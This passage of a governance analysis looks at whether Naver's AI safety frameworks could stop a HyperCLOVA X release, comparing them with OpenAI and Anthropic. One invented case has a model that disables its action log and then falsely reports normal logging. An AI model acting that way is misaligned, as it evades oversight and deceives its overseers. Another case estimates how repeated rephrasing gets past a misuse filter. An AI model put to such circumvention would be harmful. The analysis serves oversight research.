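| **Board or its committee** | 2024: same ban. 2026: no ban | Yes, in both | No stated power before it decides | None published |

The service team can stop a launch immediately, which helps when it shares the tester's concern. But a body has the power to block a release only if it can stop a launch that the team wants to go ahead with.

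The chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, is probably the person best placed to stop a launch quickly. A chief executive can ordinarily tell a product team to wait, although she might have to go through Naver Cloud. But her power would come from her job, not from either framework, so an employee could not point to a rule requiring her to use it.

The board makes the "final decision", but Naver does not specify whether that includes approving a release that the 2024 matrix forbids. If it does, the ban binds everyone except the directors. If the directors can only apply the matrix, they could refuse a release but not permit a forbidden one.

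No published case shows any of these bodies delaying or refusing a HyperCLOVA X release, but this is weak evidence that it never happened. *Corporate Governance 2026* (Park, Cho and colleagues, 2026) explains that Korea has no general rule requiring companies to describe their AI governance, incidents or controls just because they use AI. A company must disclose these only when they are material to its business or when leaving them out would mislead investors. Naver could therefore have postponed a model for safety reasons without telling anyone outside the company.

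### An invented case of help with a biochemical weapon

In a hypothetical case, a HyperCLOVA X chat model is two weeks from release. A chemist on the red team finds that it gives substantial help with making a biochemical weapon, including correcting mistakes in a plan. The service team thinks a filter will solve the problem and wants to keep the launch date.

| Step | 2024 framework | ASF 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
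| The chemist reports the finding | No instruction on whom to tell or by when | No instruction on whom to tell or by when |
| Someone classifies the risk | **Instruction:** use the risk assessment matrix. None on who judges the need for safeguards | **Instruction:** use the nine categories and the impact matrix. None on who settles a dispute |
| Naver acts on the result | **Instruction:** withhold the model until further measures reduce the risk | **Instruction:** establish suitable safety measures in advance |
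| Someone checks the safeguards | **Instruction:** deploy only if they have proved effective. None on who checks | **Instruction:** evaluate the service against Naver's safety standards. None on what follows a failure |
| The matter goes to the board | **Instruction:** the working group chooses what to raise. No criteria or deadline | No instruction on how it gets there |
| The release waits during escalation | No separate instruction; it waits only if someone has already classified the need for safeguards as high | No instruction |
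| The board decides | **Instruction:** the board or its committee takes the final decision | **Instruction:** the same |

The 2024 framework comes close to providing real power to block a release here. Once someone classifies the model as a general-purpose system with a high need for safeguards, the release must wait, even if the directors never hear of it. The chemist would need agreement on the classification but not a senior ally.

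The service team could withhold that agreement. It might argue that safeguards are hardly needed because a determined chemist could find the same help in a library. Naver does not say who would settle the argument or whether the launch could go ahead in the meantime. With two weeks to go, if the launch proceeds unless someone stops it, the team only has to prolong the argument until the launch date. The team would have a reason to settle the matter quickly and bring good evidence if the launch required clearance first.

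Under ASF 2.0, the service team could add its filter and say that it had followed the instruction. Suppose the filter stops 95% of dangerous requests. Someone who rephrases a request 60 times would have this chance of getting at least one answer, if each attempt is independent:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

Real attempts are not fully independent, but the calculation shows why a model can have a filter that isn't effective. The safety evaluation in ASF 2.0 might reveal the weakness. The AI Safety Center could then advise the team to wait, but neither the center nor the chemist could point to a published rule requiring the release to wait.

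Even the 2024 framework, which made working safeguards a condition, left it to Naver to show that they worked. Stelling and colleagues scored the framework 10% for showing that its safeguards against misuse are sufficient, and 0% for outside verification because it has no provision for it.

### An invented case of a model evading human control

In the other invented case, Naver Cloud is testing a HyperCLOVA X model that can carry out long computer tasks alone. In three of 200 test runs, the model switches off the log of its actions and then reports that logging worked normally. Naver Cloud plans to publish the weights in a week, and nobody has built a service on the model yet.

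The 2024 framework first sets the timing of reviews, which are quarterly unless a sixfold rise in training compute brings one forward. Suppose the last review was five weeks ago and the new model used only twice the training compute of its predecessor. The next review would then be about eight weeks away, long after the release. Naver's general duty to assess risks at every stage would still apply to the engineers who saw the behaviour.

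They would then have to decide what the result meant without a published standard. If the model switched off its log in three of 200 runs, the developers could reasonably call that a software fault. But if customers gave the model 10,000 tasks a day and the rate stayed at 1.5%, it would switch off its log about 150 times a day.

The 2024 scale does not require any action after a bad result, even if the engineers agree that the behaviour is alarming. Naver would withhold the model only if a manager were willing to apply the misuse matrix to it.

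The escalation instructions are the same as in the biochemical case, and again Naver does not tell anyone to hold the release in the meantime. Unless the developers agreed to wait or a senior manager made them, the weights would be public before the directors met.

Naver says its safety evaluation under ASF 2.0 examines whether an AI service "operates as intended". A system that disables its own log does not, so an evaluator could object to it without having to predict a catastrophe.

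But the evaluation is for AI services, and this model is not yet part of one. The model's developers must follow the center's guidance, which may well cover such behaviour, but ASF 2.0 contains no instruction to test for it before publishing weights. It also does not specify how the finding would reach the directors or whether the release should wait for them.

Even the board's authority becomes slightly less certain. ASF 2.0 gives the directors the final decision on the safety matters that the framework "seeks to manage and oversee", and a manager could claim that odd behaviour in a model without users is not one of them. The claim is weak, since Naver also makes the AI Safety Center responsible for safety from the model to the service. But with a week to go, the dispute might not be settled before the release.

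### Who decides at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic describe their decision processes in more detail than Naver does. Stelling and colleagues quote versions of these policies from 2025, and Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, so the quoted versions may not describe how either company decides now.

In OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group receives a report on a model's dangerous capabilities and another on the planned safeguards. The group recommends what to do, but OpenAI's leadership decides and can do so without the group. A safety committee of the board can demand information and review decisions, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

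At Anthropic, similar reports went to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties included approving relevant training and deployment decisions. Anthropic asked for feedback from inside and outside the company but had no standing committee to make recommendations. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, received the decision and the reports. The passages that Stelling and colleagues quote do not give the board the power to reverse the decision.

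On paper, Naver's board is therefore in a stronger position than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. It makes the final decision, while OpenAI's board steps in afterwards and Anthropic's mainly receives information. But OpenAI's directors have an express right to see how the process works and demand reports from management, which Naver's frameworks do not give its directors. That right may matter more than the power to make the final decision, because directors cannot refuse a release they have not heard about.

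This doesn't prove that the American arrangements work better. According to Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic weakened one of its security standards a week before it released Claude Opus 4, a model that required that standard. They also note that Anthropic's 2026 policy moved away from commitments to pause unilaterally. xAI released Grok 4 without publishing the usual document on a model's testing, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. Naver, like any company that writes its own rules, could change them when they become inconvenient.

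### Outside assessments of the 2024 framework

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation, made the fullest outside assessment of Naver's framework. They scored each company only on what it had written in its framework, from 0% for no mention of a practice to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher did the initial scoring on the governance criteria, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

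Their quotations match Naver's 2024 text, so the scores do not apply to ASF 2.0. Naver got 10% overall, the second-lowest result of the twelve companies and well below the median of 18%. It did better on governance, with 17% against a median of 20%, which put it ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. The separate governance scores are more informative:

| Governance criterion | Naver | Highest score |
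|---|---|---|
| Board committee overseeing risk decisions | 90% | 90% |
| Protocol for deciding whether to release | 50% | 75% |
| People who can challenge management | 10% | 50% |
| Reporting of risks to senior management and the board | 10% | 75% |
| Named owner for each risk | 0% | 75% |
| Executive risk officer | 0% | 75% |
| Escalation procedures for incidents | 0% | 75% |
| Internal audit of AI risk management | 0% | 50% |
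| Protection and encouragement for staff who speak up | 0% | 90% |

More than half of Naver's governance result comes from its score for the board committee. Oversight has a weight of 20%, and the board committee makes up half of that, so Naver's score of 90% adds nine of the 17 points. The only evidence for that score is one line in which Naver gives the final decision to "the board (or the risk management committee)".

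That is a generous measure of blocking power, because Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they check whether a company describes a process, not whether the process is any good. They credit Naver with a committee that makes decisions about risk, but give the company only 10% for the reporting that would bring those decisions to the committee. They found the release protocol's matrix clear but noted that Naver did not fully explain who made decisions or on what basis.

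Naver's zero for speaking up is also relevant to the two invented cases. Anthropic, which scored 90%, let employees anonymously report breaches of its policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer and promised a route to the board for complaints about that officer. Naver's 2024 framework gives its testers no such route.

ASF 2.0 might not change the governance result much. Naver now has an executive in charge of risk, and scoring that role at 75%, the same as Anthropic's, would add 2.5 points. But the new matrix no longer forbids any release. If the score for the release protocol fell from 50% to 10%, the level of companies with vague protocols, Naver would lose the same 2.5 points. The 75% and 10% scores are illustrative, not a new assessment by SaferAI.

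METR compares twelve policies without grading them. It found that Naver had conditions for halting deployment, but that finding is based on the old matrix and is not evidence about ASF 2.0.

Naver did at least keep its promise in Seoul to publish a framework. Stelling and colleagues count it among the twelve companies that did so, while six other signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not. The commitment text published by the UK government also lets companies change their approach later if they publicly explain the changes and their reasons. Naver has explained why it turned from models to services, but not why it removed the ban on deploying high-risk systems.

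### Naver's possible replies

Naver could answer that its models are less capable than frontier models, which makes both hypothetical cases less likely. Withholding a model also prevents little harm if an attacker can get the same help from a stronger one. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 frameworks allowed for this argument by letting each company consider what other developers had already released.

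This is a reasonable point for the biochemical case, though Naver has not written it into its own rules. Stelling and colleagues identify a drawback, which is that standards can fall across the industry if every company measures its risk against its competitors. The argument has little force in the other case, because a model that hides its actions from the people running it is a problem for them however capable competing models are.

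Naver leaves the final decision to its directors, most of whom are not responsible for launching products. This is a strong formal safeguard and an unusual one, since nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for board oversight of risk. But it works only if a finding reaches the directors before the release, and neither framework ensures that.

The most persuasive reply is that Naver's internal rules may be fuller than its published ones. Stelling and colleagues accept that their method can underrate a company with good practices and sparse documents. There is some evidence of this at Naver, which got 0% for escalation procedures even though its investor report describes a working group that can call emergency meetings. ASF 2.0 also refers to unpublished safety standards, which might include a rule that a release must wait for the result.

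Outsiders cannot rely on rules they have not seen. Naver could fix this by publishing two sentences, one stating that a release waits while a serious finding is under review and one naming who can lift the hold. Neither would reveal anything useful to a competitor or an attacker.

### Whether Korean law could stop a release

South Korea's AI Basic Act applies to HyperCLOVA X at least in part, since Park and colleagues describe transparency and safety-related duties for generative AI as well as for high-impact uses. It is less certain whether the Act's safety duties for models above a compute threshold apply. By the usual estimate, the first training stage of HyperCLOVA X 32B Think took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. If the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, the later stages would have needed more than 80 times as much compute as the first to reach it, which is very unlikely. The Ministry of Science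 and ICT oversees the AI-specific duties. Park and colleagues mention no requirement to get its approval before a release, so the ministry probably could not block one in advance. They do not say whether it could order Naver to withdraw an unlawful model after launch.

Naver faces more legal pressure through its directors' duties than through rules on its models. Park and colleagues write that Korea does not generally require boards to have an AI committee or a director who specialises in AI. But directors have a general duty to supervise risk and internal controls, and they may be liable if they fail to ensure that the company has adequate controls for AI. Shareholders can enforce that liability by suing on the company's behalf. A Naver director who learned that a dangerous model could be released before the board had considered it would therefore have a personal reason to demand a rule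 that releases wait for the board.
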